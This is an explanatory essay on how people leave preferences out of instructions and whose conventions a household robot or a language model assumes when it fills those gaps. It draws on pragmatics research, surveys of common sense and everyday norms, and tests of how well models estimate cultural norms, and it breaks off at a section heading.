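# Whose common sense fills the gaps in underspecified instructions

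## What does an instruction leave unsaid, and what can fill the gap?

An instruction is underspecified when several outcomes would satisfy it but the person who gave it would accept only some of them. Most everyday instructions are like this. Pragmatics, the study of how people use language to communicate, examines how listeners cope with them, and the question has become more practical as people give household and office work to robots and software. A helper who grew up nearby usually guesses what the speaker meant. A machine, or a helper from elsewhere, may interpret the instruction differently and act on it before anyone notices.

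The principal is the person whose instruction an agent carries out. The agent may be a robot, a program or a hired human. An omitted feature is an aspect of the outcome that the principal cares about but that is not in the instruction. A default is the value that an omitted feature takes when nobody states one.

The instruction "Put the shopping away and set the table for my parents" leaves out where the eggs, bread and medicines go, which utensils belong on the table, and when the family will eat. It also leaves out whether shoes come off at the door, in which case someone should put slippers out before the parents arrive. Suppose a household robot, new to the job, carries out this instruction the same way in two invented homes, Ruth's and Paul's.

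| Omitted feature | What the robot does | Ruth's home | Paul's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Puts them in the fridge | Right | Wrong: they go in a bowl on the counter |
| Bread | Puts it in a cupboard | Right | Wrong: it goes in the freezer |
| Medicines | Puts them in the bathroom cabinet | Right | Wrong: they go in a locked box, because a toddler visits |
| Shoes | Puts out no slippers | Right: guests keep their shoes on | Wrong: guests take their shoes off |
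| Utensils | Lays knives, forks and spoons | Right | Wrong: the family eats with chopsticks |
| Mealtime | Has the table ready at half past six | Right: dinner is at seven | Wrong: dinner is at five |

The robot followed every word of the instruction in both homes. *Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on the limits of plain English for programming computers, provides a notation for what went wrong. It describes a task by a space M of possible outputs, a set C_exp of constraints that the speaker states, and a set C_imp of constraints that the speaker intends but does not state. For each constraint c, c(y) is 1 if the output y satisfies it and 0 otherwise. An output y is acceptable only if c(y) = 1 for every c in both sets. Ruth and Paul say the same sentence, so they share C_exp, but their C_imp differ, and the robot's work satisfies Ruth's and not Paul's.

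Silence can also mean that any outcome would suit the speaker, but here we are concerned with omissions where the principal does care. Paul has a place for the eggs and assumes that everyone knows it. He is not delegating the choice, as a manager does when telling an engineer to "handle the deployment" and trusting the engineer's judgment (an example from Wagner and colleagues).

### Why speakers leave so much out

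People leave more out of an instruction when the task has more steps. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people demonstrations of 15 object-moving tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Instructions grew only from 9.1 words for a single action to 15.8 words for three or more, while the share of necessary actions, objects and destinations they expressed at all fell from 0.95 to 0.74. One type of omission Xu and Wu distinguish is a missing destination, as in a request to put a mug and a cup "away". Participants had just watched the correct outcome, so the figures measure how people compress a task they know, not how much people's preferences differ.

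In the experiment reported in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), participants could look at a reference image as often as they liked while instructing an assistant. They still left out details that mattered to the result, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for the omissions.

A better explanation is that speaking is slower than understanding, so people save effort by leaving out whatever the listener can supply. Levinson (2024), in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics*, says people can physically produce at most seven or eight syllables a second, and cites measurements of about 39 bits of information a second across many languages. Listeners can easily follow a recording of fast speech played at three times its speed.

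Levinson describes several rules of thumb that make this possible. The most relevant to household instructions is "Simple form suggests normal extension", which means that a plain description invites the stereotypical reading. Someone who hears "She opened the door" assumes that she turned the handle and pushed, while "She caused the door to open" suggests that something unusual happened. *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes an earlier wording of the rule, "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified". By this rule, "set the table" means setting it in the usual way, and a principal who wants something else has to say so.

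Another of Levinson's rules, "What isn't said, isn't meant," seems to imply the opposite. A robot that applied it to the eggs might conclude that Ruth has no requirement about where they go. Bultinck (2001), in *Review of Levinson, Presumptive Meanings*, uses Levinson's example "There's a blue pyramid on the red cube" to distinguish the two rules. A listener infers that no cone stands on the cube because the speaker didn't mention one. The speaker also doesn't say how the pyramid rests there, and the listener infers that it touches the cube directly, as things usually do when one is "on" another. The inference about cones depends on an obvious contrast between words (pyramid, cone) that the speaker could have used. "Put the shopping away" sets up no such contrast between fridge and counter, so the robot should look for the usual place for the eggs, just as the listener assumes the usual contact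 between pyramid and cube.

Linguists disagree about whether stereotypical readings of this kind are a separate category. Levinson holds that listeners arrive at them without help from the context and drop them when they do not fit. Sperber and Wilson, and Carston after them, reject such defaults and hold that listeners infer these readings from context. According to the Stanford entry, experiments leave some room for automatic readings but suggest that reasoning matters more than theorists first assumed. On either account, an agent in a kitchen needs to know beforehand what the usual case is.

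Omission works very well when speaker and listener share that knowledge. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a program alerted human participants to problems in a time-critical task, sometimes without giving a problem's exact location. Someone going by the words alone would have picked a correct location 29.0 percent of the time. The participants could also use what they knew of the situation, and their first click was correct in 793 of 855 cases, or 92.7 percent. The short alerts took about 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.8 for the full ones.

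In a stranger's kitchen, it is harder to tell where the eggs go, because they fit in both the fridge and the bowl. Xu and Wu found a similar difference in robots. With full instructions, the best control program they tested succeeded on 38.0 percent of tasks. Its success rate fell only to 35.2 percent when it had to work out from the scene which object or place a description meant, but to 26.9 percent when the instruction omitted both the object and the place.

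### Whose stereotype it is

Under Levinson's rule a listener assumes the normal case, and "normal" has no content until someone settles on a group. The psychologist Herbert Clark supplied the vocabulary for this. Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, a chapter of the book *Using Language*, defines common ground as the sum of what people mutually know, believe and suppose. On the version Clark prefers, a proposition p is common ground for the members of a group if some basis b meets these conditions:

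- every member has information that b holds;
- b indicates to every member that every member has that information;
- b indicates to the members that p.

For Paul and his parents, p might be that eggs go in the bowl, and b might be their years of breakfasts together in that kitchen. Each of them was there and knows that the others were too. The robot was not there, so b fails the first condition for Paul and the robot.

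Clark divides common ground into communal and personal, according to what it is based on. Communal common ground is based on shared membership of a group, such as a nation, a profession or the speakers of a language. Once two people recognise each other as members, they can take for granted what members take for granted. Clark's examples for Americans include driving on the right, eating three meals a day and wearing dark clothes to funerals. Personal common ground is based on what two people have done, seen or talked about together. Friends have a lot of it and strangers, by Clark's definition, have none. It can be quite private. For example, one couple in a study Clark cites used "Let's go for a bike ride" as an invitation to smoke marijuana.

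Paul's egg bowl is a household convention, a value that the members of one home treat as settled. It belongs to the family's personal common ground, even if it feels to them like something everybody knows.

Speakers leave out more or less depending on which group they think the listener belongs to. In an experiment that Clark recounts, a Harvard student named Kingsbury stopped pedestrians in Boston, asked in a local accent for the way to a nearby department store, and got brief directions. When he added that he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, people gave longer directions with more landmarks. A robot that speaks fluently and without a foreign accent may give its principal the same cue as Kingsbury's local accent, so the principal leaves out details that the robot needs because it has much less local knowledge.

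When people talk to each other, they often discover such a misjudgment quickly. Isaacs and Clark had pairs of people arrange postcards of New York landmarks, one directing and the other sorting, without telling them who was a New Yorker. After two postcards, participants could tell New Yorkers from others 85 percent of the time by how their partner named a building or failed to recognise it. A robot that unpacks the shopping without talking to anyone can't discover a misjudgment this way.

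A new agent does have what Clark calls outside information. Someone who learns that a woman is from New Zealand can assume that she knows the price of petrol there, without knowing the price themselves. Likewise, the robot can be sure that Paul's home has a place for eggs and a usual hour for dinner, without knowing where or when. In a 2025 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark argues that the only community English-speaking chatbots share with people is "English speakers", and that without a biography they can build little personal common ground. But this argument is about belonging to a community, and a language model may well have been trained on text describing how people in many different communities store their eggs. Its difficulty on the first day in Paul's kitchen is that it has little reason to choose one community's practice over another's.

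A language model given an underspecified instruction will probably fill the gap itself. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports that all the language models tested on underspecified building instructions filled in the missing parts without being given examples or told how.

The reference population is the group from which the agent takes its idea of the normal case, such as a country, a culture or all users of a product. The population default, or majority convention, is the value that most people in that group would want. Choosing the group is a separate decision, because communities nest. Clark's example runs from North Americans to Californians, San Franciscans and the residents of Nob Hill, a single neighbourhood. Paul, too, belongs to a country, a city, a generation and perhaps a religion, and the majorities in these groups may disagree about eggs or mealtimes. How often people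 differ on such things has to be measured. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, note that a cook who asks for "the knife" may mean a butter knife, a bread knife or a steak knife, and that the listener has to infer which from the context. A loaf on the board may show which knife the cook means, but the listener can't tell from an empty dining table whether this family uses knives at all.

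Levinson's rule leaves people with unusual wishes one safeguard, which is to word them unusually. But they can do this only if they know their wishes are unusual, and the false consensus effect, a well-documented bias that Clark reports, makes this harder to recognise. When researchers showed Columbia University students a picture of General Alexander Haig, about half could name him, and those students expected many more of their fellow students to recognise him than the others did. If the bias extends to domestic habits, Paul, who has seen eggs in a bowl all his life, is especially unlikely to think of mentioning it.

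### Three ways to respond

An agent that meets an omitted feature can impute the population default, learn the personal default, or treat the omission as unresolved.

Imputing means filling the omitted feature with an inferred value and acting on it without asking. If most homes in the robot's reference population refrigerate eggs, the robot puts them in the fridge in both Paul's and Ruth's homes. This reasoning resembles what logicians call a default rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to work by Reiter in 1980. Such a rule concludes C from A, provided that B is consistent with everything known. Here A is that these are eggs to put away, B is that this home is like most others, and C is that the eggs go in the fridge. If the robot sees a bowl of eggs on Paul's counter, that counts against B and blocks the conclusion.

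The personal default is the value that one particular principal takes for granted. To learn it, the robot needs evidence about Paul, such as the half-full bowl, the memory of Paul moving the eggs out of the fridge last week, or a remark over breakfast. It then puts the new eggs in the bowl, still without asking. On the first day there may be little evidence, and later the robot can misread what it has stored. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, compared pairs of conversation histories in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement and the user either accepted or ignored it. They credited an agent only if it acted on the accepted proposal and asked about the ignored one. Across four language models and several memory systems, the best combinations did both in 23 percent of the pairs. The robot would make the equivalent mistake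 if it suggested the fridge while Paul was on the phone, got no answer, and from then on remembered the fridge as Paul's wish.

An unresolved omission is an omitted feature for which the agent does not commit to a value. The robot can ask Paul a clarification question ("Where do you keep the eggs?"), wait until he comes home, or choose a reversible action, such as leaving the eggs in their closed carton on the counter, since moving them later takes a few seconds.

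An agent does not have to handle every part of an instruction the same way. The same robot might lay the table as most people would, go by the bowl when handling the eggs, and ask about the medicines, because in a home that a toddler visits, a wrong guess about tablets is more dangerous than a wrong guess about forks.

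## How far do people agree on what goes without saying?

A robot can lay the table as most people would only if there is a usual way to lay it. Researchers have measured how much individuals agree about everyday claims and about where objects belong in a room, and how much societies agree when judging everyday behaviour. Nobody in these studies gave an agent an instruction, so the results are only indirect evidence about features that an instruction leaves out.

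### Claims that people call common sense

Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, collected 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as self-evident or at least plausible. They asked people for some and took others from news articles, political campaign emails, aphorisms and databases built to teach computers common sense. They recruited 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person rated 50 claims picked at random, which gave about 23 ratings per claim. For each claim, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

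Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, summarises how the answers become scores for a claim i:

- Consensus is c_i = 2|p_i − ½|, where p_i is the share of raters who agree with the claim. It is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all answer alike.
- Awareness, a_i, is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's answer.
- Commonsensicality is m_i = √(a_i c_i), which is high only if consensus and awareness are both high.

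*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) gives two examples from the same data. 89 percent of raters agreed with "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic", and every rater expected most others to agree. Consensus is therefore 0.78, awareness is 1 and commonsensicality is 0.88. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed with "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Its consensus is 0.14, so its commonsensicality could not exceed 0.38 even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly. With so few raters, a 12 to 9 split is also hard to distinguish from an even one.

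People agree most about plain, factual statements concerning the physical world, according to CSSLab, the University of Pennsylvania laboratory where Whiting and Watts work. Liu adds that claims about technology, natural science and geography scored higher than those about philosophy, social science and religion. A household robot deals with physical things like eggs and forks, but it needs to know what Paul wants done with them, and even near-total agreement in a survey of beliefs about the world doesn't settle that. "Eggs go in the fridge" looks like a statement of fact, but Paul may know that most people refrigerate eggs and still want his in the bowl.

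Age, education and politics made little difference to how commonsensical raters were, while those who were good at reading others scored higher. The choice of reference population can still matter, because two groups can match the majority equally often but depart from it on different claims. Ruth's relatives and Paul's, for example, might each have five unusual habits with none in common.

Whiting and Watts also measured how much a whole group shares. In what they call pq common sense, a fraction p of the people give the same answers on a fraction q of the claims. Nobody could rate all 4,407 claims, so they trained a statistical model on 102,300 ratings to predict the missing ones. Liu reports that in a sample of 50 claims, only about 8 percent of people gave the same answers on a quarter of the claims, and close to zero percent did on half. Larger groups had fewer beliefs in common, and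 Whiting told Magubane (2024), a writer for the university's news site, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their own".

The figures don't support so strong a conclusion about domestic matters. The statistical model tended to overestimate agreement, so the true overlap on those 50 claims is probably smaller. However, Whiting and Watts chose the 50 to range from the most to the least commonsensical, and a list of ordinary household habits might contain fewer claims that divide people evenly. Nguyen and colleagues also point out, in the 2026 journal version of their paper, that "humans" here means English-speaking Mechanical Turk workers.

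### Ten majorities at once

Even when people agree strongly on each point, most of them can differ from the majority on at least one. Suppose an instruction omits ten features, 90 percent of people want the same thing on each, and a person's wish on one feature gives no clue to their wishes on the others. About 35 percent of people (0.9^10) would then be in the majority on all ten. A robot that always follows the majority would get at least one feature wrong in about two homes out of three, and at least two wrong in about one home out of four.

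The result depends heavily on the size of each majority and on how much the instruction omits:

| Share of people in the majority on each feature | In the majority on all of 5 features | On all of 10 | On all of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Whiting and Watts's figure of 8 percent fits this pattern. A quarter of 50 claims is 12 or 13. If these were independent and about 82 percent of people agreed on each, about 8 percent would agree on all of them.

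Real habits aren't independent. A family that eats with chopsticks may well be more likely to take its shoes off at the door, because both habits are common in some of the same countries. The share of people in the majority on all ten features could be anywhere from zero, if each feature had a different tenth of the population as its minority, to 90 percent, if the same tenth were the minority on every feature. Clustering like that of chopsticks and shoes should push the true figure above 35 percent.

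Clustering changes who suffers from the mistakes, but not their total number. Ten features, each with a 10 percent minority, together produce an average of one wrong guess per home, whether or not the features are independent. In the extreme case, the robot makes no mistakes in nine homes and ten in the tenth, so the average customer looks well served, but the family in the tenth home can't use the robot at all.

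### Where things belong in a house

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) come closer to the robot's actual job in *Housekeep*, a test in which a simulated robot tidies a house without being told where things go. To get the human judgments they needed for scoring, they showed 372 Mechanical Turk workers an object and a room and asked them to sort the room's furniture and appliances into three groups: places where the object might be before someone tidied up, places where it would be afterwards, and places where it was unlikely to be at all. Ten people judged each combination of 268 kinds of object and 17 kinds of room.

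Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that happen by chance. It is κ = (P − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer and P_e is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. About 90 percent of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale is a kappa of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

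Even this overstates how much the annotators agreed, because Kant and colleagues calculated kappa using only the eight of the ten annotations that agreed most with each other. For example, if eight people put the eggs in the fridge and two put them on the counter, 29 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 64 percent. Without the two dissenters, all 28 remaining pairs agree. Trimming may remove careless answers, but it also removes answers from people whose kitchens are unusual, as Paul's is.

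Agreement was highest for sports equipment, tools and stationery, which have specific places such as an office desk or a garage. It was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food. Kant and colleagues explain that people differ in where they like to keep these things, and that packaged food, for example, can go in a cabinet, on a shelf, on the counter or in the refrigerator. This low agreement is a problem for a robot putting away the shopping, because shopping is largely food and a wrong guess about where to put medicines can be dangerous.

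Housekeep turns these judgments into a population default by simple majority, counting an object as correctly placed if more than half of the annotators called the place correct. A robot could therefore get full credit for putting the crackers where only 55 percent of people would accept them. Kant and colleagues also report a softer score, the proportion of annotators who accept the placement, which shows how much they disagree.

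The annotators judged rooms that belonged to nobody, and they may have pictured a typical house rather than their own. If so, real homes differ more than the data suggest. But annotators could name several correct places, so some of the measured disagreement may be between people who would tolerate each other's choices. If one person accepts only the cabinet and another accepts the cabinet or the shelf, they disagree about the shelf, but a robot that used the cabinet would satisfy both. The annotators also worked individually, so the data don't show how far members of one household agree.

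### Differences between societies

One obvious choice of reference population is the country where the principal lives, which an agent often knows. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as eating, singing, arguing and using a mobile phone, were in ten situations, including a funeral, a library, a job interview and a party. They used a six-step scale, coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). On average, about 54 people in each society rated each of the 150 combinations.

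Eriksson and colleagues found norms "varying far more across situations than across societies". Whether singing is acceptable depends much more on whether one is at a funeral or a party than on the country. People in different societies also object to the same things for similar reasons. The researchers split the societies in half according to whether people there gave priority to protecting individuals or to loyalty, authority and purity, then compared what each half thought was wrong with each behaviour in a given situation. The correlation between the halves was 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense. People in both halves tended to see kissing in a job interview as vulgar and laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate.

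People differ mostly in how strict they are. Societies that put individuals first were more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Scores on this dimension ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point went with an appropriateness rating 0.28 higher. That predicts a gap of about 0.9 between the two countries on a scale that spans 5 points. Norms also change slowly. Among the 12 behaviours that a survey had covered twenty years earlier, the largest average shift was 0.56, towards more acceptance of crying.

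A robot needs to know more than a country's average, because its principal may be far from that average. The survey offers a clue to how far. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), who used the survey to test language models in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, estimate that sampling noise makes up about a fifth of the variance between societies' averages and real differences make up the rest. The variance of this noise equals the variance among individuals divided by the number of raters. With n raters, the variance among individuals in a society is therefore n × (1/5)/(4/5), or n/4, times the real variance between societies. For 54 raters this is about 13 times. Some combinations had far fewer raters, which makes the ratio smaller, but even an effective number of 20 would leave it at 5.

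This is a rough calculation, and some of the variation between individuals must come from careless answers or from people using the scale differently. But it suggests that two people from the same country can easily differ more about a particular behaviour than the average opinions of two countries do. Learning that Paul lives in Japan, for example, would improve the robot's guesses but leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

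The samples were not nationally representative. On average, 70 percent of the participants in a society were students, and the average age was 28. This probably matters little for comparing societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling found that averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for the full samples, and the participants' broader values matched representative surveys fairly well. It matters more for measuring differences within a society, since students may be more alike than the population as a whole.

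A more serious limitation for household agents is that nearly all the survey's situations are public. Someone who sings in a library will soon get complaints, and this pressure should make people's norms converge. Strangers don't complain about where Paul keeps his eggs, so private habits may vary more than the survey suggests, both between countries and within them.

Ratings of appropriateness also don't measure what a particular person wants, which is what the robot needs to know. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, explain that such ratings capture people's ideas of how one should behave, which are only one part of a social norm and differ from what people regularly do. Ruth might consider it appropriate to have dinner at five and still be annoyed to find the table laid then. When several options are acceptable,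 the robot can't choose between them just by knowing that people agree they are acceptable.

### Do people know that they differ?

People could make up for this variation by mentioning whatever is unusual about their wishes, if they knew what it was. The best evidence on whether they know comes from research on the meanings of ordinary words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Half answered questions about animals and half about politicians. Each participant saw every question twice and guessed each time how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

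Asking people the same question twice helps separate within-person variation, the difference between what the same person says or wants on different occasions, from between-person variation, the stable difference from one person to another. Participants repeated their own answer 88 percent of the time, so within-person variation was small, at least over a single session. Marti and colleagues put agreement between people at 50 percent on average, ranging from 33 to 62 percent. These figures are hard to interpret. On a question with two possible answers, two people picked at random will agree at least half of the time on average, so a plain count of matching pairs could not be as low as 33 percent.

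Marti and colleagues' main analysis doesn't rely on that number. It uses a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers and adds a group only if the differences are too large to be explained by people answering inconsistently. They found between 5 and 13 distinct versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from 14 to 70 percent, depending on the animal. In a second experiment, 1,000 other people judged whether certain adjectives applied, and the numbers of versions were similar. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, for instance, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

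If words for kitchen tasks vary in this way, Ruth and Paul may disagree even about what the stated part of their instruction means. One of them could think "put away" includes wiping the shelf, while the other doesn't. Marti and colleagues didn't test such phrases, but they mention earlier work by the linguist William Labov, who found that people draw the line between cups and bowls in different places, especially for objects with unusual proportions.

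The participants had little idea how many others would answer differently. They guessed that around two thirds of people would agree with them, whether the actual share was almost zero, about 80 percent, or anywhere in between. Their estimates rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave.

Marti and colleagues connect this to the false consensus effect, the bias that Clark's students showed over General Haig. A little of this bias is reasonable, because a person who knows nothing else about the population should count their own preference as evidence of what people prefer. But that can't justify giving the same estimate of two thirds for an answer that most people share and for one that hardly anybody does.

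How accurately people estimate agreement depends on the subject. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, which summarizes Whiting and Watts's project, reports that people consistently overestimate how many others agree with statements about religion, while their estimates for technical topics are almost exactly right on average. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison for domestic habits. As with religion, people often learn these habits from their family before they meet anyone who does things differently.

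### Why the unusual wishes go unmentioned

Speaking takes effort, so suppose Paul mentions a wish only if he thinks fewer than 60 percent of people share it. If his estimates were accurate, every wish he left out would be one that at least 60 percent of people share. A robot that filled the gaps with the population default, meaning what most people want, would then be right about every omitted feature, because Paul would have told it about the eggs, the bread and everything else that sets his home apart.

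Now suppose Paul makes the kind of estimates that Marti and colleagues observed. He thinks that about two thirds of people keep their eggs in a bowl, which is above his threshold, so he doesn't mention it. He makes the same estimate for the wishes he does share with most people, and he doesn't mention those either. The robot gets the ordinary features right and the unusual ones wrong, and nothing in the instruction helps it tell them apart. Paul's estimates are also least accurate for his unusual wishes, which are the ones it does the most harm to leave out. If 65 percent of people share a wish, his guess of two thirds is nearly perfect, but if 5 percent do, he is off by about 60 percentage points.

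Asking Paul to be more thorough wouldn't solve this, because his estimates barely distinguish common wishes from rare ones, and no threshold can make up for that. If he raised his threshold to 70 percent, he would have to mention nearly everything, including the many things the robot would have done correctly anyway.

Real instructors probably judge agreement better than this version of Paul. In the study by Marti and colleagues, people's estimates rose somewhat with actual agreement (rank correlation 0.45), and people correct some misjudgments through everyday experience. Paul has seen guests walk in with their shoes on, so he may well remember to mention the slippers. But few guests have put away his shopping, and the robot may be the first outsider to handle his eggs.

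## Whose conventions does a language model assume when nobody is named?

Suppose Paul's robot runs on a language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text how texts usually continue. Paul hasn't mentioned the egg bowl, so the model has to infer from its training text where eggs are usually kept. People in many countries wrote that text, in unequal shares. Researchers have compared what models treat as usual with what people in particular places say is usual, mostly by asking about everyday behaviour rather than kitchens.

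### Predicting the average American

Models predict social norms best when the question names the United States. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They had ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had scored the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and they asked several models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89 percent of the variation in the real averages, and GPT-5's explained 91 percent.

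GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average human rating by a mean of 0.68 points, and the ratings of all 555 participants were further from it. GPT-5, with a mean error of 0.81, came closer than 99 percent of them. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. Strimling and colleagues defend it by arguing that a person who rates appropriateness is reporting a shared norm more than a personal preference. In the same group's 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, 320 people also estimated the American norms, and the six models in the study still clearly outperformed the average person.

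A robot that needs the American population default for some public behaviour could reasonably get it from a language model. But the participants scored badly mainly because they differ from one another, and the robot has to work for one of them.

The same data can be used to estimate the size of this problem. Suppose the model's estimate differs from a scenario's average rating by e, and one person's rating differs from that average by d. The model's error for that person is then e − d. Since d averages out to zero across people, the mean squared error is e² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings. Strimling and colleagues report a median standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings per scenario, which makes σ about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. With e at 0.68, the typical error is about 2.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a model that knew every average perfectly.

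Even if careless answers inflate that spread, better knowledge of the average would hardly help the robot predict what one American thinks.

The models also share some of their mistakes. People rated the appropriateness of reading in church at 6.4, but GPT-4.5 guessed 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also guessed too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and scripture, while the models' answers reflected the general idea of someone reading during a service. Errors correlated between every pair of models, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.60, so a robot maker can't rely on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

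### Contested claims that look settled

An average would be safer to act on if the model could also estimate how many people depart from it. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this ability, using 4,407 claims collected by Whiting and Watts. They asked each of 35 models whether it agreed with each claim and whether most people would. They then treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that agrees, so 90 percent means 90 people out of 100. Finally, they calculated each claim's commonsensicality score in this population and compared it with the score from real people.

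The best models' scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.60, which is about the most anyone could expect from a model. GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.13. Many models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0, answered "yes" or "no" with near certainty even where people were divided, so nearly all their scores were close to 0 or 100 percent. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably comes from the later stages of training, which reward a model for producing preferred answers and so narrow the range of answers it gives.

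A robot built on such a model couldn't use the model's confidence to decide when to be careful. People disagree a lot about where the medicines go and mostly agree about where the tennis racket goes, but the model might be equally sure about both.

Nguyen and colleagues also scored each model as if it were a survey participant. Only 10 of the 35 did better than the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, beat 64.5 percent of people. GPT-4.5 beat everyone in Strimling and colleagues' study, but that study used a different task. It measured distance from an average on a fine scale, and nearly every individual differs somewhat from the average. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often answers matched the majority's yes or no, which ordinary people's answers do most of the time. Their claims included many aphorisms and opinions, and almost all the models did better when the claims were only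 about facts or the physical world. Most of the 35 models are also several generations old.

### Telling the model which country

If a prompt doesn't indicate whose conventions apply, the obvious remedy is to add that information, for example that Paul is from Japan. Eriksson and colleagues tested how much this helps, using their survey of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. They gave four models the name of a society and a scenario, and asked for the average rating people there would give on the survey's scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They repeated the question five times for each of the roughly 13,500 combinations of society and scenario.

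| Model | Size of differences between societies, as a share of the surveyed size | Correlation with the surveyed pattern | Average error in points | Share of people further from their society's average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 | 58% |

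All four models made societies look too similar. If the real averages of two countries differ by one point, the models typically put them less than half a point apart. Even after Eriksson and colleagues corrected for sampling noise in the survey, the models produced only 47 to 54 percent of the real variation between societies. Within a society, however, the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, such as a funeral and a party, spreading their ratings more widely than people did.

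The models also often misjudged which societies were stricter. For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues correlated the model's estimates with the survey averages across societies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates ranked and spaced the societies perfectly, and 0 would mean that they gave no indication of which societies were stricter. The models' average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, or from 0.26 to 0.40 after correction for noise in both sets of numbers. GPT-5.4 did no better than the older GPT-5, though it ran without the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5 used.

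The last column of the table shows how much the earlier American result depends on the country. GPT-5 came closer to the average than 99 percent of Americans, but in the typical society in this survey the figure was only 55 percent. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable because the scenarios and scales were different, but even within this survey the figure ranged from 5 to 94 percent, depending on the society.

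#### Kissing and newspapers

Accuracy varied a lot with the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was nearly the same for the other models. People who object to the well-predicted behaviours tend to call them vulgar. Accuracy was not similarly higher for behaviours that people find inconsiderate or senseless.

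Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, which would give models more to learn from. They treat this as provisional because the survey covers only 15 behaviours. If they are right, models probably have less to learn from about household habits. Guidebooks warn travellers about kissing in public, but few people write down which shelf the crackers go on or how late is too late for dinner, partly because it seems too obvious to mention. The habits people leave out of instructions may often be the ones they leave out of everything else they write.

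#### Does it help to use the local language?

Eriksson and colleagues wrote their prompts in English. To check whether this made the models less accurate, they repeated part of the test for 16 societies in the languages of the original questionnaires. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the average error fell by at most 0.11 points. The differences between societies also grew, closing 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall.

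Larger differences aren't necessarily more accurate, however. Eriksson and colleagues also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 about all four in Turkish instead of English, the spread of its estimates rose from 41 to 74 percent of the surveyed variation, but the estimates captured less of the real differences (a slope of 0.24 instead of 0.40, where 1 would be perfect). People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes comparing the two countries especially clean. None of the models reproduced the difference between them, in English or in Arabic.

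Describing the group more precisely didn't help much either. Most of the survey's participants were students, so Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about "university students" in each society instead of "people". Its estimates changed noticeably, but their correlation with the students' actual answers rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

#### How much a country's name is worth

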